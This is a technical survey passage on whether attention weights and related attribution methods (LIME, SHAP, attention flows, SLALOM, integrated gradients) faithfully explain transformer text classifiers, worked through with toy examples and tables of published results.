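Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's results on correlation but rejected the argument from alternative weights. They argued that a network learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with its other parameters, so weights inserted by hand, separately for each text, don't belong to any model. They added that attention can be one explanation without being the only one.

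Their own tests used recurrent networks. One froze the attention at equal weights and trained the rest of the network as usual. Another used a simple model that processes each word separately and takes its attention weights from elsewhere. The results are F1 scores, a measure of classification quality with a maximum of 1:

| Model and attention weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
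| Recurrent, learned | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Recurrent, equal | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word by word, equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word by word, its own | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word by word, from the recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word by word, from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The adversary in the last row is a second recurrent network that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to match the first one's predictions while moving its attention as far away as possible. On IMDb, one such network had an F1 score of 0.906 and clearly different attention, yet its predicted probabilities differed from the original's by only 0.014 on average. A complete network can therefore make nearly the same predictions with different attention weights. However, Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that the search on individual texts had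 considerably exaggerated how easily attention can change.

The equal-weights test shows whether some network can do the task without learned attention, but not whether a given trained network relies on it. "Attention is not not Explanation" conflates the two when it concludes from the test that attention can't be an explanation where a model doesn't need it. It the­refore drops two news datasets on which equal weights did almost as well as learned attention. In the three-word example, equal weights would give an output of 1.67, and the review would still be positive. But the network does use its weights, and shifting them towards "slow" can reverse the decision.

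The word-by-word test is better evidence that the weights are meaningful. Weights from the recurrent network performed better than the model's own weights on all four datasets, while the adversary's weights did badly on three. But the recurrent network processes the whole text before it assigns any weights. It could learn to attend to favourable words in reviews it will classify as favourable, and such weights would help a second model whether or not those words had driven the first model's decision.

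Of these findings, only the adversary, a second network that matches the first one's outputs with different attention weights, is impossible in the simplest one-layer network. There, the outputs for one-word and two-word reviews determine the weights, so two networks of this form that agree on every review must have the same attention. A recurrent adversary avoids this constraint because it can move information between positions and then attend to wherever the information has gone. This would also explain why its weights are such poor guides for a model that can't move information. On this reading, much of the 2019 evidence against attention concerns the mixing of information between positions before the attention layer.

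### Are attention flows Shapley values?

Another defence of attention uses cooperative game theory. In a network with several layers, one can treat the attention weights as pipe capacities and calculate the maximum flow from the output down to the words. The amount that reaches a word is its attention flow. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, argued that these flows are Shapley values, while plain attention weights are not unless all words get equal attention. They recommended flows on the grounds that Shapley values satisfy axioms of faithful explanation.

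Whether numbers are Shapley values depends on the game. For attention flows, the payoff of a group of words is the total flow through those words, calculated once with every word present. Adding a word to any group then raises the payoff by that word's flow, so the word's average contribution is its flow. The same method works for any numbers, including attention weights. If a group's payoff is the sum of its words' attention weights, "good" always adds 0.5, "slow" 0.2 and "superb" 0.3, so the weights are the Shapley values. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's claim that no game has attention weights as its Shapley values is therefore false as stated. They reach it by assuming that an absent word's attention passes to the other words, an assumption they don't make for flows.

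*Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022) calls its own version of the correspondence "trivial" and argues that the 2021 construction may also violate symmetry, the axiom that interchangeable players receive equal shares.

An explanation of the model's output needs that output as its payoff. In a one-layer network, the attention flow to each word is its attention weight, and the total flow is 1 for every review, favourable or not. With the output f as the payoff and the placeholder replacing absent words, the Shapley values were 0.84, −0.51 and 1.66.

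Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, raised a different objection, that the largest flow is often not unique. Suppose that in a two-layer network with two input words, the classification token attends to two intermediate positions with weights 0.6 and 0.4, and each of these attends equally to both words. The total flow is 1. Without exceeding any attention weight, the first word can receive anything from 0.1 to 0.9 of it, and the second word gets the rest. Both words receive identical attention throughout, so an unequal split is unjustified. In the paper's experiments, two equivalent ways of setting up the calculation gave different attributions for every sentence tested.

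Adding a penalty term makes the flow unique, and the resulting flows can then be proved to be Shapley values. Like the original proof, this one calculates the flow only once, so it gives no more assurance about f.

Their experiments are more useful than the theorem. They masked the highest-scoring tokens and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell, so a larger fall indicates a better explanation. On IMDb the average fall was 0.329 for raw attention, 0.313 for flows based on attention alone, and 0.498 for flows based on attention multiplied by its gradient, with negative products set to zero. The gradient version also beat the attention-only flows on the other four datasets, although several older methods did better on Yelp reviews.

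In the one-layer network, the product of a weight and its gradient is α_t u_t, so the improvement fits the argument for multiplying attention by the output values. Setting negative products to zero loses part of the benefit. The three words would get 1.0, 0 and 1.2, so the explanation would omit "slow", even though deleting it raises f by 0.75.

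## Can one number per word describe an attention layer?

Multiplying a word's attention weight by its output value combines two numbers into one. The other methods also end with one number per word, however much they compute along the way. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that LIME, SHAP (a family of methods that estimate Shapley values), LRP and integrated gradients all describe a classifier with the same formula:

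output ≈ φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φ_d z_d

Here z_t is 1 if word t is present and 0 if it is missing, φ_t is the word's attribution, and φ₀ is the output with every word missing. The formula is additive, so each word changes the output by the same amount whichever other words are present.

In *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues argue that one number per word is too few because transformers can't behave like additive models, and they propose using two numbers per word instead.

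### The argument from repeated words

Because attention weights sum to 1, a head returns an average of value vectors. If a text consists of a single word repeated k times, the head averages k copies of the same vector, which gives that vector for any k. The network's output is therefore the same whether the word occurs once or fifty times. An additive model adds the word's weight for every copy, so its output changes with k.

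According to Proposition 4.1 of the paper, a one-layer transformer without positional embeddings can't represent an additive model unless the output is constant or depends only on the first word. This holds whatever function follows the attention step, and even if the additive model gives a word different weights in different positions. It also extends to more layers, because identical vectors entering a layer remain identical when they leave it, and their value doesn't depend on how many there are.

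Papers on counting make the same observation, since counting a word is an additive model with a weight of 1 for that word and 0 for all others. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) notes that writing a text twice doubles every count but leaves every average unchanged. *Transformers need glasses!* (2024) proves that attention without positional information preserves only the proportions of the tokens, so it can't distinguish "10" from "1100".

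Leemann and colleagues trained networks on artificial texts made from ten words with fixed weights, such as 1.5 for "perfect" and −1.5 for "worst". The sum of the weights set the log odds of a positive label (the logarithm of its probability divided by that of a negative label). They then tested the networks on texts that only repeated "perfect", for which the log odds should rise by 1.5 with each repetition. Simple fully connected networks roughly reproduced this straight line. BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 returned almost constant values, although all three had positional embeddings.

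A four-layer BERT, for example, returned 2.5 for both "perfect" and "perfect perfect", −2.6 for "worst" and −2.5 for "worst worst". An additive model that fits these four outputs has to predict −2.6 for "worst perfect". BERT returned 0.0, which is close to the average of its outputs for the two words.

However, the networks could do well on the training texts without learning a sum. The texts averaged 15 words, and about 19 in 20 had between 10 and 20. In that range, 15 times the average weight is close to the sum of the weights, so a network that averages would have made few extra mistakes. The experiment shows what transformers tend to learn from such data, but it doesn't establish what they can't represent.

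Leemann and colleagues also computed SHAP values for the repeated "perfect". For BERT and GPT-2, the values were above the true weight of 1.5 in short texts and below it in long ones. They count this as a failure to recover the rule behind the data. But if a network returns the same output for any number of copies, each copy's share should shrink as the number grows. The SHAP values accurately described a network that had not learned the rule.

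### Texts of fixed length, and texts with a start token

The proof compares texts of different lengths. Methods that replace words with a placeholder never change the length, so the proposition doesn't apply to them.

A network with a fixed input length can be exactly additive, like the plus-minus network used to test the LIME theorem. If every word and the placeholder have the same g, replacing word t with the placeholder in a text of T positions lowers the output by (u_t − u_h)/T, whatever the other words are.

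The same network is not additive under deletion. Suppose all three words in the example have g = 1, like the placeholder. With replacement, keeping only "good" gives 0.67, keeping only "superb" gives 1.33, and keeping both gives 2, which is the sum. With deletion, the outputs are 2, 4 and 3, and 3 is not the sum of 2 and 4. So whether one number per word is enough can depend on how one removes the words. With replacement, the errors of an additive formula come from words whose g differs from the placeholder's.

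Even for texts of varying length, the result is fragile. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* points out that a positional embedding that marks only the last position removes the limit on counting. Leemann and colleagues reply that positional embeddings hardly matter in practice, because the network's feedforward layers would have to undo the softmax for every possible text, which is far more than they can handle. But if attention is uniform, undoing the average only requires multiplying it by the length of the text, and that rule works for all texts.

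The proof also treats BERT's classification token as an ordinary word. In practice, this token starts every text, so even a text that repeats one word does not consist of identical tokens. *Counting in Small Transformers* (2024) describes a network that uses such a start token to count. The more often a letter occurs, the less attention goes to the start token, and the feedforward network computes the count from that amount of attention.

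A start token can make the one-layer network nearly additive. Suppose the start token has g = 1,000 and an output value of 0, while each word has g = 1 and an output value of 1,000 times its intended weight. The output for a text of n words is then the sum of their intended weights multiplied by 1,000 / (1,000 + n). Thirty copies of "perfect" give 43.7, whereas a true sum would be 45. A larger g for the start token would bring the two closer.

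Some recent language models don't satisfy the first premise. According to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), GPT-OSS and MiMo-V2-Flash add a learned number to the softmax denominator in each head, so the weights on the tokens sum to less than 1. A large enough learned number would have the same effect as the start token above.

The proposition therefore holds for the one-layer network only without positions, padding or a start token that receives attention. It also doesn't quantify the errors of an additive formula, which are tiny in a short review with a lot of padding.

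### A value and an importance for each word

Leemann and colleagues propose an alternative called SLALOM, the Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model. It is a surrogate, like LIME's linear model, but it gives each word two numbers, a value and an importance. Its output is the average of the values, weighted by the softmax of the importances.

This is the formula for a single attention head, with the output value u_t as the value and the score s_t as the importance. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the output, so SLALOM fixes the sum of the importances.

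If a model has this form and isn't constant, 2n − 1 texts are enough to recover the value and importance of each of n words. The method is the same one that recovered the example's attention weights from its outputs. The n one-word texts give the values, and pairing each word with a reference word that has a different value gives the importances. The method is sound, but the paper's proof reverses the sign of the difference in importance, which would make "superb" more important than "good" in the example.

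The minimal procedure is numerically unstable on real models, so Leemann and colleagues use two others:

- SLALOM-eff runs the model on thousands of random pairs of words from the text, and adjusts the values and importances by gradient descent until the surrogate's outputs match.
- SLALOM-fidel deletes up to five random tokens at a time from the full text. It holds the importances fixed and solves for the values, then does the reverse, and repeats.

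If the model being explained is exactly a SLALOM, fitting to two-word texts should give the same answer as fitting to reviews with five words removed. On a real transformer the answers may differ, because these two kinds of text can be very different.

### Fitting the three-word example

In the example with replacement, the placeholder counts as a fourth word whose value and importance are both 0. The table compares SLALOM with LIME's linear fit, whose coefficients come from the earlier calculation.

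| Words kept | Output | SLALOM | LIME, default bandwidth | LIME, infinite bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| good | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| slow | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.16 | −0.24 |
| superb | 2.40 | 2.40 | 1.95 | 1.93 |
| good, slow | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| good, superb | 2.44 | 2.44 | 2.65 | 2.96 |
| slow, superb | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.60 | 1.61 |
| all | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.30 | 2.64 |

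At the default bandwidth, LIME's fit has the wrong sign for "slow" on its own. At infinite bandwidth, it overestimates "good, superb" by 0.52. The softmax divides attention among the words, so their joint effect is smaller than the sum of their separate effects. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) identifies the softmax's redistribution of attention as a source of interactions in language models too.

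SLALOM's perfect score is unsurprising, because the network is a SLALOM by construction and the surrogate has seven free numbers (four values and three differences in importance) to fit only eight outputs. The seven altered texts that LIME samples are just enough to determine those numbers, so only the full review tests the surrogate. SLALOM correctly predicts 2 for it, and LIME doesn't. With longer texts, the surrogate has to fit many more outputs per number. A review of 20 different words has more than a million altered versions, which SLALOM describes with 41 numbers.

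SLALOM can fail when a layer has two heads. In the two-head example from the first section, the two words have output values of 2 and −2 in one head and −2 and 2 in the other. Either word alone gives an output of 0, but both together give 1.6. SLALOM has to give each word a value of 0, so it predicts 0 for the pair. A linear model with φ₀ = −1.6 and a weight of 1.6 for each word fits all three texts. A full description of a layer with K heads would need two numbers per word for each head, which is twelve per word for the six-head network of Lopardo and colleagues.

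### How far off are linear surrogates in practice?

Fidelity is how well a surrogate predicts the model's output on altered texts. One measure is R², the share of the variation in the outputs that the surrogate accounts for. The best linear fit to the eight outputs above has an R² of 0.90.

In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) measured R² for a DistilBERT sentiment classifier on 160 film reviews. They used 10,000 test versions of each review, with random sets of words replaced by UNK. Their method, also called SPEX, fits a surrogate that includes interactions between words.

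| Words in the review | SHAP | LIME | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 32–63 | −0.25 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| 128–255 | −3.94 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| 1,024–2,047 | −17.31 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

A negative R² means that an explanation's predictions are worse than predicting the average output every time. SHAP does badly because Shapley values have to add up to the output for the full text, which doesn't make them accurate when half the words are missing. LIME is a fairer test of what one number per word can do, and it accounts for most of the variation at every length. Using more samples doesn't let it account for the rest. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found that with more samples, the fidelity of a linear surrogate levelled off, while that of a surrogate with interactions kept rising.

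The result also depends on the task and the size of the pieces. *ContextCite* (2024) reports that a linear surrogate can be faithful for Llama-3-8B if most pieces of the context have no effect on a given statement in the model's answer. But when Kang and colleagues removed whole sentences from questions that require facts from several articles, LIME's R² was only 0.38 to 0.53.

SLALOM would not fix all of these errors. In one example from Kang and colleagues, "Her acting never fails to impress", the double negative makes the sentence favourable. A SLALOM output always lies between the smallest and largest word values, so if "never" and "fails" both have negative values, "never fails" must be negative too.

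Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten tokens from texts given to sentiment classifiers and compared the predicted change in output with the actual change. The mean squared error of SLALOM-fidel was up to 70% below that of the next best method, AttnLRP with its scores treated as a linear model. But SLALOM-fidel had an advantage because it learns from texts with one to five tokens missing, much like those in the test. LIME normally removes between one word and all of them. Fitting a linear model to SLALOM-fidel's own samples would have shown how much of the gain comes from giving each token a second number.

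Their artificial texts allow a cleaner comparison because they fitted SLALOM and a linear model to the same transformer outputs. SLALOM had the lower error for all 12 combinations of architecture and depth, by 11% (a two-layer GPT-2) to 72% (a one-layer BERT). Because the rule behind those texts was additive, this is good evidence that the trained networks were closer to averaging than to adding.

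### Is one score enough for ranking?

Many readers only want to know which words mattered most, so Leemann and colleagues combine SLALOM's two numbers into one "linearized" score. They start from α_t (u_t − f), the slope of the output as a word fades out, and drop f, reasoning that it is the same for every word. But dropping f can change the ranking, because f is multiplied by each word's own α_t. In the example, it moves "good" from last place to second by absolute size. Lopardo and colleagues' LIME formula omits the same term.

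The linearized score is still sensible for some purposes because it ranks words by α_t u_t. Removing words in that order reverses a one-head network's favourable decision with the fewest deletions.

The table compares it with other methods. The results are averaged over BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, except for the running time, which is for a single six-layer model and 5,000 samples where a method needs them. The Naive Bayes column gives the rank correlation between a method's scores and the word weights from a simple classifier that counts how often each word occurs in favourable and unfavourable film reviews. The human attention column gives the probability that a word people marked as important in a restaurant review scores higher than one they didn't. The insertion test adds the highest-scoring words first (lower is better), and the deletion test removes them first (higher is better).

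| Method | Naive Bayes | Human attention | Insertion, IMDb | Deletion, Yelp | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLALOM-eff | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.049 | 0.80 | 2.0 |
| SLALOM-fidel | 0.51 | not reported | 0.032 | 0.69 | 3.8 |
| LIME | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.094 | 0.66 | 3.9 |
| SHAP | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.032 | 0.85 | 11.6 |
| AttnLRP | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.041 | 0.79 | 0.02 |

The second number adds little when ranking words. SHAP, which had a very poor R², ties for first place on the insertion test and scores best on the deletion test. AttnLRP matches or beats SLALOM-eff in three of the four quality columns, is only slightly behind in the fourth, and takes a hundredth of the time, though it needs access to the model's internals. SLALOM-eff is faster than LIME and SHAP because it runs the model on texts of only two words. On the much larger BLOOM-7B, with 1,000 samples, it took 0.6 seconds, compared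 with 16 for LIME and 25 for SHAP.

The Naive Bayes column needs some caution because its weights describe the reviews, not the network. A faithful explanation would score badly if the network had learned something else. SLALOM-fidel, which Leemann and colleagues designed for fidelity, scores well below SLALOM-eff in this column.

They also conclude that the two numbers serve different purposes, with values closer to the Naive Bayes weights and importances closer to human attention. The first difference is clear (0.64 against 0.34), but the second (0.724 against 0.716) is too small to mean much.

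One score per word works less well for choosing a set of words. Suppose a reader wants to find the two words whose deletion changes the example's output the most. "Slow" and "superb" have the largest individual deletion effects, but these cancel when both words are deleted. Deleting "good" and "superb" lowers the output from 2 to −1, although deleting "good" alone has no effect. The values and importances determine the output for every subset, so the reader can use them to find the right pair. Butler and colleagues found a similar advantage in large models, where features chosen by accounting for interactions changed the output over 20% more than those chosen by single scores.

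### What the second number asks of the reader

A reader can add up the numbers in an additive explanation. Students in *CoAX* (2026) reasoned this way unprompted when they had to predict an AI's decisions without seeing an explanation. They estimated how far each attribute pushed the decision in either direction and added up the estimates in their heads. They also focused on only a few of the five attributes.

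The same habit would mislead a reader of SLALOM. The values in the example add up to 5, but the output is 2. To calculate the output, the reader has to exponentiate the importances, turn them into shares and use those shares to take a weighted average of the values. To see the effect of removing each word, the reader has to repeat the last two steps without it.

Experts may also struggle to interpret interactions. The participants in the user study of *FINCH* (2025), a tool for displaying interactions, all had a lot of experience with machine learning, and they found the display of interaction effects the hardest part. Kang and colleagues warn that working through interactions by hand can be slow. A more accurate explanation also doesn't necessarily help people predict a model's behavior, as *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* found with single-score explanations. Leemann and colleagues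 list interpretability as a requirement for SLALOM but leave user studies to future work.

With separate scores for value and importance, the reader can tell apart words that would get the same single score. A deletion effect near zero can mean that a word gets almost no attention, or that it gets a lot but has a value close to the average of the others. In one film review, SLALOM gave "the" a positive value but a very low importance, so other words easily override it. "Good" in the example has half the attention and no deletion effect, but it would matter a great deal in a more negative review.

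Leemann and colleagues used this to look for weaknesses in a BERT model trained on film reviews. They computed both numbers for about 1,200 tokens from 15 reviews and kept the words with high importance. Some of these, including "somehow", "probably" and "surprised", had strongly negative values although they don't obviously express criticism. The researchers got the model to classify a favourable review as negative by making four small edits, such as adding some of these words, that left the review's meaning essentially the same.

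## Do the formulas survive in deeper models?

The exact formulas so far apply to one attention layer followed by a linear readout. Practical models add skip connections, feed-forward layers and more attention layers, and those that generate text also use causal masking, which stops each position from attending to later ones. Some of these additions disrupt the formulas much more than others.

### Skip connections and feed-forward layers

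Lopardo and colleagues say that their analysis adapts easily to skip connections, because adding a layer's input to its output is linear. In their network, the prediction comes from the position of the classification token, so a skip connection would only add that token's own embedding. This embedding is the same for every review, so the output would shift by a constant and the ordinary words would keep their gradients, deletion effects and LIME coefficients. This may be why adding skip connections didn't improve performance.

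In a deeper network, each position also passes its own vector on to the next layer, so the derivative of position i's output with respect to the vector at position j gains a direct term, which is the identity matrix if i = j and zero otherwise. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) includes this term, along with the value and score routes, in its derivative of a whole attention layer.

A feed-forward layer causes more trouble, because the slope for fading a word out no longer has to match the sign of the deletion effect. Suppose the toy network passes its output f through a single unit that returns f − 2.5 if this is positive and 0 otherwise. For "good, slow, superb", f is 2 and the unit returns 0. Small changes to any word leave it at 0, so every gradient and every Gradient×Input score is zero. But deleting "slow" raises f to 2.75 and the unit's output to 0.25.

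With many units, the gradient formula still holds if the fixed row W_ℓ is replaced by a row that depends on which units are active. A word's output value then depends on the rest of the review. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (2023) illustrates the same point with an example in which the third token has the most influence before the feed-forward step and the fifth has the most after it. This can happen even though the feed-forward layer processes each position separately, because each position's vector is already a mixture of several tokens.

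### A second attention layer

A second layer takes its keys and values from the first layer's outputs, so the score and output value at each position can now depend on every word.

A two-layer network with skip connections can process the review "not good" as follows. In the first layer, the position of "good" attends almost entirely to "not" and picks up −4. The skip connection adds the original 2, which makes −2. If "not" is absent, the position attends to itself, picks up 0 and stays at 2. In the second layer, all the attention falls on the position of "good". The output is −2 with "not" and 2 without it, so "not" has an effect of −4. But the deletion formula, applied to the last layer, gives "not" an effect of 0 because its attention weight there is 0.

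The formula correctly gives the effect of deleting a position's vector from the last layer, but the vector at the position of "good" also carries the effect of "not". The split into value and score routes has the same problem, because a value that one word passes on in the first layer can change another word's score in the second.

The second layer's query changes too, because the classification token has collected information from the words. A short calculation shows what this adds. Let x be any number in any word's embedding, and let a dash mark the derivative with respect to x. With scores s_r = q k_r, as in the toy network,

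f′ = Σ α_r u_r′ + q Σ α_r (u_r − f) k_r′ + q′ Σ α_r (u_r − f) k_r

The first sum comes from the values, the second from the keys and the third from the query. In the one-layer network, only the perturbed word's value and key depend on x, so the first two sums reduce to the two terms of the gradient theorem. The third sum is zero because q is fixed.

The third sum is the query term. In a one-layer model only the classification token needs this term, but with a second layer any word can have it. The term multiplies the change in the query by the covariance of the keys and the output values. In the three-word example the query is 1, so the keys equal the scores and the covariance is 0.243, which equals the excess in the Gradient×Input scores. Suppose that raising the output value of "slow" slightly also lowers the query by the same amount. The slope of f is then 0.2 − 0.243 = −0.043, whereas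 the one-layer formula gives 0.2.

The query term also has no factor α_t. A word that gets no attention in the last layer can therefore still have a large gradient, because it can change how much attention other positions get.

*A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers* (Do and Thai, 2026) derives the same three parts for a general attention head and shows that the query part vanishes if all the attended tokens are identical. It also proves exactly when a small difference between two inputs shrinks under fixed attention weights but grows when the weights can change with the input, and it finds such cases in pretrained transformers. This counts against methods that hold attention constant, since the part they leave out can outweigh the rest.

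For large changes, *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses Shapley values to divide a head's effect among query, key and value. It runs the head on mixtures of activations from an original and an altered prompt. The three channels have only eight combinations, so the calculation is exact, and the three shares add up to the head's total effect.

### Causal masking

Under a causal mask, a classification token at the start of the text could attend only to itself, so the prediction has to come from the last position instead. In a single layer, that position still attends to every word, so the softmax algebra doesn't change. But the query now comes from an ordinary word, so that word's gradient includes the query term from the start.

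With more layers, the mask makes a word's position matter even if attention ignores content. Suppose every position attends equally to itself and everything before it, and each layer passes the vectors on unchanged. The table gives the weight of each word in the last position's output. In the bottom row, each layer weights the skip connection and the attention equally.

| Network | good | slow | superb |
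|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Two layers | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Two layers with skip connections | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

Early words gain influence in deeper models because later positions already contain information from them. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) finds the same drift towards early tokens in its general analysis of masked attention. Skip connections give the last word a direct route to the output, so the middle word has the least influence.

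### Six layers, one review

In their one experiment on a deeper network, Lopardo and colleagues trained a classifier with six layers of six heads each on the IMDB reviews. It reached an accuracy of 82.22%. For the 99-token negative review they had used to illustrate their LIME formula, they compared LIME's coefficients with the first layer's attention weights, averaged over its heads. The correlation was −0.424, or 0.672 with the absolute values of the coefficients. They conclude that the coefficients and attention weights have a significant relationship.

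They attribute the minus sign to the review being negative, but that can only be part of the explanation. If every coefficient had been negative, the two correlations would have been the same size. The signed one is weaker, so some words must have had positive coefficients, and we can't identify those words from the attention weights.

A single review can't show how much the correlation varies between reviews. Even for this review the correlation is uncertain, because the paper doesn't give the number of words used to calculate it. If we treat words as independent, the 95% interval around 0.672 runs from 0.52 to 0.78 for all 71 distinct words, but from 0.07 to 0.91 for ten words. The experiment also doesn't test any of the formulas. It compares LIME with attention alone, in one layer of six, and the paper gives no figure for attention multiplied by a value or a gradient. The result supports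 little more than the claim that attention and LIME can be related in a deeper network.

### Integrated gradients inside a layer

Conservation of integrated gradients holds for any smooth function, so it needs no new proof in a deeper network. Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026) use this in *LIG* to analyze the layers of BERT. They apply integrated gradients separately to the attention step and to the step that follows it, which includes the feed-forward network. At each output position, they measure how far the output vector moves as the inputs go from a baseline to their real values, and divide that distance among the inputs. To calculate a token's share of the layer's output, they multiply its share of each head's output by that head's share of the layer's output, then add the results over the heads.

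Suzuki and colleagues compared these composed shares with integrated gradients on the whole layer, using 1,700 sentences. The average distance between the two sets of shares was 0.214 at best when every token started as a copy of the output token, and 0.769 at best with a whole-layer baseline of zero. They warn against comparing numbers across baselines, but the skip connection probably explains much of the gap. The composed calculation holds the skip connection's input fixed, while the whole-layer calculation lets it change. When the output token is the baseline, its own vector stays fixed, so neither the skip connection nor the query changes, as in the one-layer formula for integrated gradients.

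LIG therefore inherits that formula, and its scores add up, unlike those of plain gradients. But it still depends on a baseline, and using distance adds a problem. If all three output values in the example changed sign, f would go from 2 to −2, but its distance from the placeholder output of 0 would stay the same. The words would get the same scores, although "superb" would now lower the output. LIG also works only within each layer, so it doesn't trace a prediction back to the words. Suzuki and colleagues leave large language models to future work.

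### LIME for a model behind an interface

Companies often give access to a language model's output text but not its gradients, and every altered prompt costs money. *RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) queries the closed model once and keeps its answer. It then runs a smaller open model on altered versions of the prompt and measures how that model's probabilities for the answer change. A weighted linear regression on the results gives each part of the prompt a score. The weights depend on the distance between the original and altered prompts in the open model's embedding space, not on the number of missing words.

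In one test, the closed model was GPT-4o-mini and the open one was Qwen-8B. On 50 short questions with hand-labelled influential words, the method reached an AUROC of 0.563, compared with 0.431 for gSMILE, an earlier method that queries the closed model again for each altered prompt. AUROC here is the probability that a labelled word scores higher than an unlabelled one, so 0.5 is chance. A second test asked whether the sentences that support an answer scored higher than the others:

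| Sentences in the context | 2–3 | 4–5 | 6–8 | 9–11 | 12 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE-LIME | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Removing one sentence at a time | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

The top row uses the best sampling settings for each group, chosen on the same examples. The last column is based on only 24 examples, and its second-best settings scored 0.68. Even so, the advantage over single removals is fairly consistent. LIME and single replacements give the same result in a one-layer network with short reviews and a lot of padding, so this gap suggests that sentences interact much more strongly in this setting.

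Like LIME, the method uses an additive model, so it cannot represent those interactions. It also discards the sign, because its scores are absolute coefficients divided by their total. This would turn LIME's 0.70, −0.35 and 1.44 for the three words into 0.28, 0.14 and 0.58. The method does reduce the cost and remove the noise from comparing freshly generated texts. But it explains how Qwen-8B responds to the prompt, and GPT-4o-mini may respond differently.

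### Multiplying attention by something

Most methods that build on attention weights in deep models start from attention multiplied by its gradient, which in one layer is α_t u_t. In *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) set negative gradients to zero and average this product over all layers and heads of BERT. They then compute Shapley values for games defined on the resulting table. In the version that performed best, the value of a group of words is the sum of its entries in the classification token's row. Each word's Shapley value is then its own entry, up to scaling, as they acknowledge, and the same holds for plain attention weights.

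They tested the scores by masking the top-ranked tokens and measuring how far the output for the predicted class fell (higher is better):

| Method | SST-2 | IMDb | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention from the classification token | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
| The same, multiplied by gradients | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| Gradient version using all rows (Grad-SAM) | 0.152 | 0.115 | 0.086 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.163 |

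Using the gradient accounts for the values, which attention alone ignores, and improves the results greatly. Restricting the table to the classification token's row helps about as much. In the reverse test, which keeps only the top tokens, SHAP did better on IMDb. Like the flows of Azarkhalili and Libbrecht, the method still leaves out words such as "slow".

The paper's second method measures the effect of a concept, such as stripes. It finds a direction in an image model's internal vectors that separates striped images from others, and measures how steeply the class score rises along that direction at each image patch. Eggen and colleagues multiply each slope by the classification token's attention to the patch, then average the results. In one layer the slope already contains α_t, so this counts attention twice. If the direction raises every attention score equally, it can't change the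 output. The slopes for the three words are then 0, −0.6 and 0.6, which sum to zero, as they should. Multiplied by attention, they become 0, −0.12 and 0.18, so the method would give a positive effect.

How to combine layers is a separate question. GAE, an older method, combines attention and its positive gradients across layers using matrix products. *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) found that terms involving two or more layers are so small that the result is mostly a sum of single-layer terms. Such a sum would give little credit to "not" in the two-layer example, where "not" affects the output only through the position of "good".

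*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) learns a coefficient for each head, so that the weighted sum of attention predicts the effect of removing part of a language model's context. It doesn't use gradients to produce its scores, and it reports quality comparable to methods that need much more computation. A coefficient per head can separate useful heads from useless ones, but it can't replace a separate output value for each word, so all 16 words in the plus-minus network would get the same score.

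*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) holds a language model's attention, normalization and feed-forward non-linearities constant, which makes the model linear, and then traces influence between its internal features. This extends the value route to any depth but omits the key and query terms.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that some faithfulness tests keep each token with a probability equal to its attribution. A method with larger attributions on average therefore retains more of the text, and can look more faithful for that reason alone. The paper corrects for this and proposes its own attribution method for language models, which combines gradients and attention.

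### Exact results beyond one layer

Since 2025, no one appears to have published a closed formula for word attributions in a trained softmax network with several layers. The existing exact results cover untrained networks, attributions to layers instead of words, or models without a softmax.

Chowdhury's formula applies to a decoder before training. Random queries and keys make attention nearly uniform, so the score route vanishes. The derivation also drops normalization and the feed-forward layers, leaving only the value route and the skip connections. A word's influence is then an entry in a power of one known matrix. The bottom row of the causal masking table gives the two-layer case. In an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model, the formula's profile had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the measured gradients.

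The abstract describes the dip in the middle of the text as of order 1/(H − 1)! for H layers, but that rate comes from the formula without skip connections. For 24 layers with equal weight on skip and attention, the full formula gives about 10⁻⁴ halfway through the text, compared with about 10⁻²⁶ without skip connections. The dip also appears in measured gradients, which were about 100 times as large at the ends of the text as in the middle before training, and about 1,000 times as large afterwards. The size of a word's gradient in a language model therefore partly reflects the word's position in the text.

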